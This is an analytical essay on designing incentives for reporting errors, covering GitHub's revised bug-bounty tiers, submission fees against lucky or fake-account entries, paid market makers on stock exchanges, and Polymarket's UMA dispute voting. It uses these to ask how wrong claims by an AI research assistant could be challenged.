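GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, has tried to keep its bounty programme open by asking more of the people who submit reports. GitHub's *Raising the bar* requires a working demonstration of the attack. Reporters may use AI, but they must verify the output of any tool before submitting it. Valid but minor findings earn branded merchandise instead of money.

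Requiring a working attack is an excellent way to filter bounty submissions, because a working attack is hard to fake and quick to check. Someone challenging a wrong drug dose can't submit anything quite equivalent. The closest might be an exact quotation from the official drug label, which a program could compare with the original. That would prove the quotation is genuine, but someone would still have to decide whether it applied to the patients in claim 417.

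In July 2026, GitHub went further and split its programme in two. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) sets out fixed rates for the public and higher ones for an invitation-only group:

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub now pays at most half of its former rates in its public bug bounty programme and reserves its top rewards for a VIP tier, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw used to earn anyone at least $20,000. Researchers qualify for the VIP tier with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers to the public programme can send up to four reports while they build a track record on HackerOne, the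 company that hosts it.

Someone who qualifies with two high findings receives $10,000 for them, while an invited researcher would get $40,000. The $30,000 difference works much like an entry fee, but only people who find real bugs pay it, and they pay nothing in advance.

If incidental researchers care little about the size of the reward, GitHub will lose few of their reports by cutting its public rates. But the productive newcomers who joined Google's programme seem to have come for the money, and GitHub now offers such newcomers its lowest rates. Four reports would qualify the pharmacologist for the higher rates, although a single good finding would do so only if it counted as critical.

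A programme can also have an AI system screen reports before people read them. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 50 of them valid, and the system passes on 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the others. People would then read 140 reports instead of 1,000, but would miss 5 real flaws. Wang and colleagues treat how well such systems perform in practice as an open question. The system can test a reported software attack by running it, but it has to use judgement on a disputed drug dose. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, so a developer's own AI filter might discard the reports the developer most needs to see.

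### Fake identities and lucky entries

A limit of four reports per account does little if one person can open ten accounts. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies this problem in contests where people and AI agents improve a shared solution, such as a program that has to run as fast as possible. Each improvement becomes public, and everyone builds on it. These contests reward progress instead of finding errors, but they have the same problem because accounts are easy to open and submissions are easy to make.

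Prizes awarded by rank are easy to cheat by entering under several names. Suppose the two participants with the largest total improvements to a score win $600 and $400. Carol raises the score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it to 14 in two steps of 5. If Alice submits both steps under one name, she gets $600 and Carol gets $400. If she submits them under different names, each name has 5 points to Carol's 4, so Alice wins both prizes.

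Zanolini and Le reapplied the published rules of a $20,000 contest to the entries in one of its two tracks. They found that the winner of the later round could have collected $9,600 instead of $6,000 by using two names. They don't suggest that anyone did this.

Their remedy is to pay for each step according to a price curve Φ that the sponsor fixes in advance. A step that raises the score from *x* to *y* earns:

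Φ(*y*) − Φ(*x*)

At $100 a point, Alice earns $1,000 and Carol $400, however many names they use. Someone who copies Alice's work and adds 0.01 of a point earns $1. Splitting an improvement in two doesn't increase the total payment, because the two payments add up to the original one. Hanson's market maker has the same property, and Zanolini and Le classify their rule as a version of it.

Shared bounties can also reward people for using extra accounts. If two people report the same error and split $1,000, each gets $500. If one of them reports it from two accounts, she gets two of the three shares, or $667. Zanolini and Le cite an analysis that found this problem in software auditing contests, even though those contests reduce the value of a finding when several people report it.

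Paying by the step isn't enough when the measurements are noisy. Training the same AI model twice gives slightly different scores, so a change that does nothing will sometimes look like an improvement. Zanolini and Le tested a change that only renamed a variable, comparing one run with the change to one run without it. The change was accepted in 8 of 20 trials, which would have earned $8,480 at $100 a point.

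One proof shows that a sponsor can't avoid paying for useless changes by designing a cleverer reward. When scores contain ordinary random noise, a useless change can by luck produce any set of scores that a real improvement can. A rule that never takes money back and sometimes pays for real improvements must therefore also pay something, on average, for useless ones. Anyone who can submit useless changes for free will keep submitting them.

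### How a fee removes the profit

The sponsor can charge for each attempt what luck is worth. Zanolini and Le's rule first tests a change and accepts it if it beats the current best by a set margin. It then measures the change again and pays according to the second result, because the first was probably a little lucky. The fee needed is:

*b* = *p*₀λ*s* / √(2π)

Here *p*₀ is the chance that a useless change passes the first test, λ is the payment per point, and *s* is the standard deviation of the second measurement. The term *s* / √(2π) is the average apparent gain from noise alone, counting losses as zero.

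In the simulations, *p*₀ is 16%, λ is $31.47 and *s* is about 31 points, which gives a fee of $61.78. One simulated contest had a $20,000 budget and included a cheat who submitted 100 useless changes. The cheat took $16,707 on average when payment depended on the first test and $6,172 when it depended on the second. When the fee was also charged, the cheat lost about $5, which is indistinguishable from zero given the simulation's margin of error.

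The result depends on honest testers, independent and normally distributed errors, and an upper limit on the noise that the sponsor sets in advance. The limit is the weakest assumption, because contestants write the code and can make its results noisier on purpose. When useless changes were twice as noisy as planned, the cheat made $10,036 despite the fee. A fee high enough for the noisiest program that Zanolini and Le tested would be about $422. Honest contestants in the simulation made two submissions each and earned about $1,005, so the fees would take 84% of their pay.

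The idea also works for error bounties, because it requires only a limit on the average payout for a worthless report. Suppose the bounty on the research assistant's claims is $1,000, and the judge mistakenly upholds 2% of reports against correct claims. Someone who reported all 1,000 claims without reading them would be paid for the 20 real errors and about 20 correct claims, an average of just under $40 a report. A fee of $40 a report would remove the profit. If judging costs $100 a report, though, the sponsor would have to charge more to protect its budget.

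Fees best deter people who keep track of their profits. Many people who submit bad AI-written reports may sincerely believe them. They would presumably stop after losing a few fees, but enough newcomers would still keep the judge busy.

### Whom a fee would keep out

A fee is hardest on people with one small thing to report. In Zanolini and Le's simulations, a fee 1.5 times the basic one made real improvements of less than about 5 points unprofitable. In a bounty programme, it would most affect incidental researchers, who make up most participants and send reports only if it is worth the trouble. A $40 fee is also much harder to afford in some of Google's 68 countries than in others, and some students and hobbyists couldn't risk it. The first few reports could be free, but new accounts would then have to cost something, because people could otherwise avoid the fee by opening new ones.

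Refunding the fee when a report is accepted is easier on people who are right, but in the simulated contest the fee would have to be $73.46 instead of $61.78. Zanolini and Le prefer a non-refundable fee because they can prove only for that version that a high enough fee also stops people from splitting one improvement into several. They also considered larger deposits, but one that covered nearly all bad luck would be about $3,260 for each accepted step, roughly twice what such a step earns.

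Refundable stakes are a poor fit for existing bug bounties, where a report can fail even when the reporter is right. Google may close a correct report because another researcher sent the same bug first or its own staff had already found it. Most reports to its main programme did not lead to a bug, even before submissions surged. The company would have to refund stakes on honest duplicates, and reporters would have to trust it to identify them.

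### The sponsor as judge

In all these programmes, the company that pays the bounty also decides whether the reporter has earned it. Google's rules for the open-source programme leave payment "entirely at our discretion" and allow the company to cancel the programme at any time. A panel can decide that several reports describe one bug and pay once. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can only ask Google to reconsider. Google bars employees who work on the software from collecting rewards, which removes an obvious reason to plant bugs.

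Google's commitment as an anchor participant is weak. It kept the old terms for reports it received before 1 October 2026, and GitHub did the same for reports sent before 27 July. Neither company extended those terms to people who were still working on a bug, and Wang and colleagues note that valuable bugs can take months to find. GitHub's new rates took effect five days after The Hacker News reported them.

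Companies still have good reasons to treat security researchers fairly, because they want the bugs fixed and need the same people to come back. Researchers can also publish the flaw or take their skills to another company. Brokers who buy ways of breaking into software pay far more than bounty programmes do, although they want only certain types of flaw. The pharmacologist has much less leverage. No broker would buy her report of a wrong drug dose, and if the producer rejects it, she can do little except publish it herself.

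## Prediction markets and staked disputes in operation

In a bug bounty programme, one company both pays for submissions and judges them. Polymarket splits these jobs between two groups. Traders, some of them paid by the platform, keep offers open on its markets, and holders of the UMA token settle disputed outcomes. A few large participants dominate each group. The best evidence on the effects of paying traders to keep quoting prices comes from stock exchanges, where small companies have done this since the early 2000s.

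### Companies that hire a dealer

Shares in a small company can go for hours without a trade, and on an electronic exchange nobody has to make an offer. In 2002 the Stockholm Stock Exchange began letting companies pay a dealer to keep offering to buy and sell their shares. The contract limits the spread, which is the gap between the buying and selling prices as a percentage of the share price. With a 4% spread, a dealer might buy at 98 kronor and sell at 102.

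Anand, Tanggaard and Weaver (2007), in *Paying for Market Quality*, studied 50 companies that signed contracts with dealers between September 2002 and March 2004. They compared the 20 trading days before each dealer started with the 20 days after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread | 4.47% | 2.06% |
| Share of the time the spread was wider than the contract allows | 50% | 8% |
| Shares available at the best prices | 13,545 | 20,396 |
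| Trades a day | 9.2 | 14.8 |

Spreads at similar companies without a dealer fell by only 0.27 percentage points. But the number of shares traded didn't rise significantly more at companies with a dealer than at those without one.

Other traders seem to have responded with better offers. About half the time, the spread was more than a percentage point below the contract's limit. Traders other than the dealer also had their standing offers accepted more often, 12.7 times a day instead of 8.3. Although a standing checker leaves fewer errors for outsiders to find, the paid dealer apparently attracted unpaid competitors. The share of each day's price change that occurred during normal trading hours also rose from 64% to 73%, which Anand and colleagues interpret as a sign that informed traders were putting more of their information into prices.

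The 23 companies that disclosed their fees paid a fixed amount averaging 16,000 kronor a month, about $2,300 at the time. Most also paid a capped amount that depended on trading. Anand and colleagues estimate that narrower spreads saved the investors in an average company over 11,000 kronor a day. The median saving was four times the fee, but at 6 of the 23 companies the saving was less than the fee.

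The company pays the dealer while its investors get the savings, so the company benefits only if investors value its shares more highly. They generally did. Ten days after the dealers started, the Stockholm companies' shares had gained about 6% beyond what the overall market would predict. Venkataraman and Waisburd, in *The Value of the Designated Market Maker*, found a gain of nearly 5% in Paris. The figure was 3.5% for 74 small companies on the Euronext exchanges, according to Menkveld and Wang (2013), in *How do designated market makers create value for small-caps?*

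The dealers don't seem to make money from the trading. In Stockholm, their trading profits weren't distinguishable from zero. Menkveld and Wang found that dealers lost money on days with wide spreads, when the contract probably forced them to offer better prices than they wanted to. The fee therefore covers much the same loss that a sponsor covers in Hanson's market maker.

### When the dealer leaves

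Companies on the Oslo Stock Exchange have been able to hire dealers since 2004. A typical contract requires the dealer to quote prices for 85% of the trading day, with a spread of at most 4% and at least 400 shares on offer. Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2014), in *When Do Listed Firms Pay for Market Making in Their Own Stock?*, found that the average spread fell from 4.2% in the six months before a dealer started to 2.5% in the six months after. The percentage of days with any trades rose from 74% to 81%.

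At most about 22% of Oslo's listed companies had a dealer in any year. Companies were more likely to pay a dealer to make their shares easier to trade if they would soon be raising money or buying back shares, or if insiders were about to sell. An AI producer might likewise sponsor markets on its outputs in the months before a big sale and then let trading in them dwindle.

A stock's spread can widen quickly when a dealer leaves. The shipping company IM Skaugen had no dealer for a few days at the end of 2009, and its spread jumped. Imarex lost its dealer at the end of 2011, and its spread rose from about 2% to over 10% during the following year. Skjeltorp and Ødegaard chose these cases as illustrations, and give Bionor Pharma as an example of the opposite outcome.

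An anchor can also fail for reasons unrelated to the market it supports. During Iceland's banking crisis, the Icelandic bank Kaupthing left Norway's stock market and ended all its dealer contracts. Because several firms offered the service, most of its clients already had another dealer or soon found one. Competition also helps in normal times. In Paris, trading conditions improved most for shares where competition among paid dealers increased most, according to *Market Liquidity and Competition Among Designated Market Makers* (2025).

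The wording of the promise also matters. Nasdaq won approval in 2013 for a scheme in which a sponsor pays $50,000 to $100,000 a year. To earn the money, a dealer has to match the best available price for a quarter of the day and otherwise stay close to it. Skjeltorp and Ødegaard point out that the dealer can meet these conditions even if the best available price is poor. Oslo's contracts instead limit the spread itself. On claim 417 there may be no other offers to match, so a sponsor would need to specify an actual price and quantity.

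These companies chose to hire a dealer and may have been the ones that expected to benefit most, but Anand and colleagues adjusted for this and still found narrower spreads. The bigger problem in applying the results to AI outputs is that many people trade shares for ordinary reasons, such as saving for retirement. Hardly anyone would trade on Claim 417 for reasons like that, so the fee would have to cover the dealer's loss on almost every trade.

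### Paying for offers on Polymarket

Polymarket pays liquidity rewards to traders who keep competitive offers open on its markets. One trader put the total at an average of $17,000 a day. At the time, the market on whether an AI system would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had a reward of $5 a day and few offers.

The trader wanted outside funders to pay for higher rewards on AI questions. For $55,000, ten markets could each offer $30 a day in rewards for six months. The trader guessed that $30 would attract many more offers and that further increases would do less. The extra offers would help mainly indirectly, by giving the most profitable traders, who ignore markets where they can't bet much, a reason to research the question. These were informed guesses that had not been tested, and the trader acknowledged that they and others who trade on Polymarket would profit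 from the extra money.

Hanson's sponsor bears the market maker's losses directly. Under Polymarket's system, the traders who post offers bear them, so the rewards have to be large enough to make posting worthwhile. The trader thought rewards would work well for slow questions about AI's progress, whose probabilities change little from day to day, but less well where a single piece of news could cost a trader far more than the reward. For example, the price of claim 417 could go from 2 cents to 90 as soon as a pharmacologist looked at it.

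Rewards would also add up over time across 1,000 claims. At $5 a day per claim, a sponsor would spend $20,000 in four days, enough to have every claim checked once. At $30 a day per claim, the sponsor would spend $30,000 a day, well above what Polymarket was paying across its whole site.

### A few traders do most of the trading

Most of Polymarket's markets are thin despite the payments. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analysed about 1.14 billion transaction records covering 764,000 events. The top 1% of events had 64% of the trading volume, and the top 1% of accounts did 79% of the trading. Only three of the 100 accounts that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded in the most events. A scheme with 1,000 small markets would need traders who take part in many events and have enough money to make a difference.

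Trading on Kalshi's election markets is just as concentrated. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups users by how many trades they made:

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of volume | Profit or loss per $100 traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −$55.90 |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −$9.60 |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −$9.50 |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −$1.60 |
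| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +$1.50 |

Only the most active group made money. Its members are close to being standing counterparties, because other users can nearly always trade with someone in the group. But nothing in the table shows that they had promised to stay in the market.

A working paper from April 2026 by Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues examines whether such traders are skilled or just lucky. It covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025 and compares the direction of each account's trades with what random trading would produce. According to a summary by LeCompte, who reviews investment research, market makers were 0.1% of accounts and skilled traders 3.1%, and together they took over 30% of all profits. When the researchers tested the skilled traders on data they hadn't used to pick them, 44% still qualified as skilled, far more than luck alone would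 produce. The Jerusalem Post reports that roughly the same 3% of traders did most of the trading that moved prices towards the right answer, and that they tended to react first to news.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found even greater concentration in a larger set of Polymarket trades worth $67 billion, where the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. The two results are compatible because this one ranks people by how much they won, so the top includes lucky and rich traders as well as skilled ones. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted offers others had posted. People who did well one month were only slightly more likely to do well the next, and Akey and colleagues warn that even this may come from how the sample was selected.

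A small group of good traders can be enough to make prices informative. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram reports on markets about company results, such as whether BP would beat its quarterly earnings forecast. A day before the announcements, the markets were right 78% of the time, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. This result is encouraging for claims that need specialist knowledge, but specialists can only make money if other traders lose it. On these sites, the losers are a large crowd of people who bet for fun or to express an opinion.

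These trading records don't show whether AI traders will make small markets informative, as Buterin hopes. The Kalshi study sorts users by their number of trades, so it would group a language model that researches each question with a simple program that reacts to price changes, or a person who trades all day. Even good evidence that AI traders profit in busy markets wouldn't show whether they would trade in a market that holds $10.

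### How often people dispute an answer

Most Polymarket markets settle through the staked dispute procedure described at the start, with a typical stake of $750 on each side and two hours to object. If a second proposed answer is also disputed, people can submit evidence in UMA's online chat channels for 24 to 48 hours. Token holders then vote over about two days. According to Polymarket, a disputed market takes four to six days to settle. An automatic data feed instead settles markets on short-term price movements in assets such as bitcoin.

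Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the blockchain records up to the end of November 2025 and found 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers, or 1.0%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the share for UMA as a whole at about 1.5%. A question that has been disputed once is much more likely to be disputed again, as happened with about one in six of the replacement requests that followed a reset.

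An answer can be disputed because it was proposed too early, even if it later turns out to be right. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,323 UMA votes by result and found that 54% ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. Catching such mistakes is useful but takes less expertise than noticing a wrong drug dose.

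Proposed answers come from a much more concentrated group than disputes do. In November 2025, one address made 45% of the 27,378 proposals on Polymarket's newest contracts, and the top five made 71%. The 64 disputes came from 39 addresses, and the five most active disputing addresses filed 31% of them. One person can control several addresses, so there may be fewer independent disputers than addresses. Still, it is reasonable for a few regular proposers to handle the routine work while a scattered group of outsiders objects when something seems wrong.

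About 0.3% of proposals under the newest contracts were disputed, compared with 2.6% under an older version. The newest contracts use a form of UMA's system that can restrict proposals to an approved list of addresses, which might explain part of the drop. But Nechepurenko couldn't establish when the restriction was in force, and the two versions handled different markets at different times.

The stakes alone would hardly pay anyone to look for errors. A successful disputer gains at most half of the other side's $750, or $375. If 1% of proposals deserve a dispute, someone who checked all of them would earn less than $3.75 per check on average, and less than a dollar on the newest contracts. Disputers are more likely to be motivated by their bets. Someone who holds $10,000 worth of "no" contracts has good reason to watch for a false "yes" and to risk $750 disputing it. Betting therefore gives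 some traders a reason to check the outcome, which partly avoids the verifier's dilemma.

### Thirteen voters could decide

Each vote on a disputed outcome counts in proportion to the UMA tokens the voter has staked, and an answer needs 65% to pass. In late 2025, the top five accounts held 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 held more than 65%, according to *SoK* (2025). These large holders are anchor participants because they turn up and vote. A disputed market might not get a decision without them, but a handful of them can also impose a wrong one.

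Voters also have an incentive to agree with the majority, whatever the facts are. The truth is usually the easiest answer to agree on. But if a very large holder visibly backs a false answer early in the vote, smaller voters may decide it is safer to follow.

The clearest example is a March 2025 market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. No qualifying agreement existed. Somebody proposed "yes" anyway and somebody else challenged it, as they should have, but the vote still settled the market as "yes". Polymarket called this an "unprecedented" governance attack by a large UMA holder, according to a report by The Block that Liu and colleagues cite. The challenger had acted correctly but had no way to appeal the vote.

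An attack like this can be very profitable. Once the true outcome is obvious, an attacker can buy contracts on the losing side for a cent or two, swing the vote, and collect a dollar on each. UMA's main protection is that a corrupt verdict should lower the value of the attackers' own tokens. But *SoK* points out that a lower token price also makes the next attack cheaper.

To estimate how many disputed markets were worth attacking, Liu and colleagues compared the money bet on each of 3,029 such markets with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. In 24 of them (0.8%), the bets were worth more than the tokens. The estimate doesn't show that anyone attacked those markets, and it leaves out any benefit from a verdict beyond the bets themselves.

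It isn't known how often voters have money on the outcome. Miller (2026) reports in *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution* that almost 20% of the judges have financial ties to outcomes, but this short item on an investment news site is not enough to support a firm estimate.

### The Zelenskyy suit market

The argument over the Ukrainian president's clothes shows how hard it can be to tell a corrupt verdict from an unpopular one. The market asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. It drew more than $200 million in trading, according to Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*

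Zelenskyy then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some traders said this was obviously a suit, while others said it wasn't, because he had no tie and the pieces didn't match. People proposed both "yes" and "no", others disputed both, and the question went to the token holders, who chose "no". Traders who had bet on "yes" complained that a few powerful voters had made a subjective decision. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, denied any manipulation.

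Matching each vote to the voter's bets could show whether voters had a conflict of interest, but not whether Zelenskyy had worn a suit. A stricter penalty for wrong votes would not have helped either, because there was no agreed answer to judge the votes against. The mistake was in the question, which should have defined "suit" before betting began.

Other disputes have had the same cause. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes how Polymarket's system could mark only one winner of the 2024 World Blitz Championship, although Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners. Another dispute was over whether a company's bitcoin sale counted when it took place before the market's deadline but the public learned of it afterwards.

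Polymarket can publish a clarification when a question is unclear, although it says a clarification can't change the question's basic intent. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by the questions' creators, affecting 1,350 of 185,550 questions. Most came after the question had opened but before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifications help voters agree, but they also let a question's creator influence the verdict after people have placed their bets.

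### Adding an appeal

Liu and colleagues propose keeping the token vote and adding a trusted reviewer to hear appeals. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal. If the reviewer agreed with the appeal, the voters who had backed the wrong answer would lose their stakes, and the money would compensate the traders they had harmed.

For this to deter an attack, the voters must have enough to lose. Suppose a false verdict could earn an attacker π, and controlling a vote takes a share α of the stake behind it. The total stake on that market must then be at least:

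*r* = π / α

With UMA's threshold of 65%, a market where an attacker could gain $650,000 needs $1 million of stake, because the attacker would have to put $650,000 at risk to control 65% of it. Voters can use the same tokens to back several markets at once, as long as their combined obligations never exceed what they own.

Voters also need a reason to do the work. Liu and colleagues propose a fixed sum for each market, which participating voters share in proportion to their stakes. In their example, one voter has a stake of 100 and would spend 0.9 on checking the outcome, another has a stake of 1,000 and would spend 5, and the market needs a stake of only 10. Paying a fixed rate per unit of stake would cost at least 5, because the larger voter accepts a lower rate and so joins first. A fixed sum of 1 attracts only the smaller voter, whose stake is enough.

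In simulations based on past disputes, when checking an outcome cost each voter $1 on average, a reward of about $120 was enough to secure 99% of the markets that could be secured. At $4 a check, the required reward was about $480, which one forfeited $750 stake would cover. The reward rises in proportion to the cost of checking, so at $20 a check, as for claim 417, it would be about $2,400.

The rewards are low because one or two large voters are often enough to secure a market. This uses large voters efficiently, but it leaves very few people to notice if one of them makes an honest mistake. When that happens, the scheme depends on somebody appealing and on the reviewer being right. It also assumes that every question has a correct answer, and Liu and colleagues accept that it wouldn't have settled the argument about the suit.

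### Language models as arbiters

An AI model could read the rules and the evidence much faster than thousands of token holders. Wen and colleagues tested AI models on Polymarket's disputed markets, which had a combined trading volume of about $972 million. They took 259 that had reached a final outcome and asked five models how each should have ended. The models had to apply Polymarket's rules and search only for information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times per market, and the researchers used its most common answer.

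| Model | Agreed with UMA's outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 89% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o with search | 71% | 86% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The test treats UMA's outcome as the right answer, so a model that rejected a corrupt verdict would lose a point. The models might also have seen later reports of the outcome, because only an instruction restricted what they could read. Wen and colleagues don't report how well a simple rule, such as always answering "no", would have done.

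Even so, a model that agrees with the voters nine times in ten could help flag cases for review. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA in 27 of the 259 cases, so a trusted reviewer could look at those closely and spend little time on the rest. The reviewer would still miss any case where the model and the voters made the same mistake, which is a serious risk if the voters are using similar models.

The models were poor at predicting which markets would end in a dispute. Given only a market's rules and dates, they were right between 40% and 57% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend mostly on what happens later, such as conflicting news reports, and less on how clear the rules are. For the research assistant, this suggests that a producer couldn't just scan its 1,000 claims for vague wording and send the vague ones to the judge.

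### From public events to AI outputs

The lessons from these markets apply best to AI outputs that resemble the markets' own questions. A token holder could probably judge in five minutes whether a law took effect in a given year, because anyone can look that up. It is much harder to judge whether a dose is right for patients with kidney disease, and a large group of voters with no medical training might pick the answer they expected the others to pick.

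Public events also need only a short challenge period. Thousands of people know the result of an election or a football match by the time it ends, so two hours is usually long enough for one of them to object. No such event draws everyone's attention to claim 417. The pharmacologist might read it six months after it appeared, so the challenge period would have to be much longer, and the producer's stake would be tied up throughout.

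The biggest difference between Polymarket and a market for challenging AI outputs is who has a reason to object. Bets can give Polymarket's disputers a reason, and those bets exist because people enjoy betting on sport and politics. Without bets, 1,000 claims with $750 stakes would attract only people who could check a claim for less than they expected to win. Hospitals and other customers who use the answers could take the bettors' place, since they also lose money or suffer worse harm when an answer is wrong. They would need to know which answers they were relying on, so a scheme would work better if it told them.

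Polymarket's 1% dispute rate also isn't a guide to how often people would challenge results posted by an optimistic rollup. People can easily propose a market's outcome a day early by mistake. A false claim about a rollup's transactions is more likely to come from a software fault or an attempted theft, and a computer can check exactly whether the claim is true.

Large voters would be more dangerous in a market on AI outputs than these records suggest. Liu and colleagues use the money in the market to measure the incentive to corrupt a verdict. The market on claim 417 might hold only a few hundred dollars, while a ruling that the assistant gives wrong doses could cost its producer a hospital contract worth millions. A rival might gain as much from the same ruling. Their formula would treat a small stake as enough to protect the verdict, but either company could easily afford to buy the verdict.
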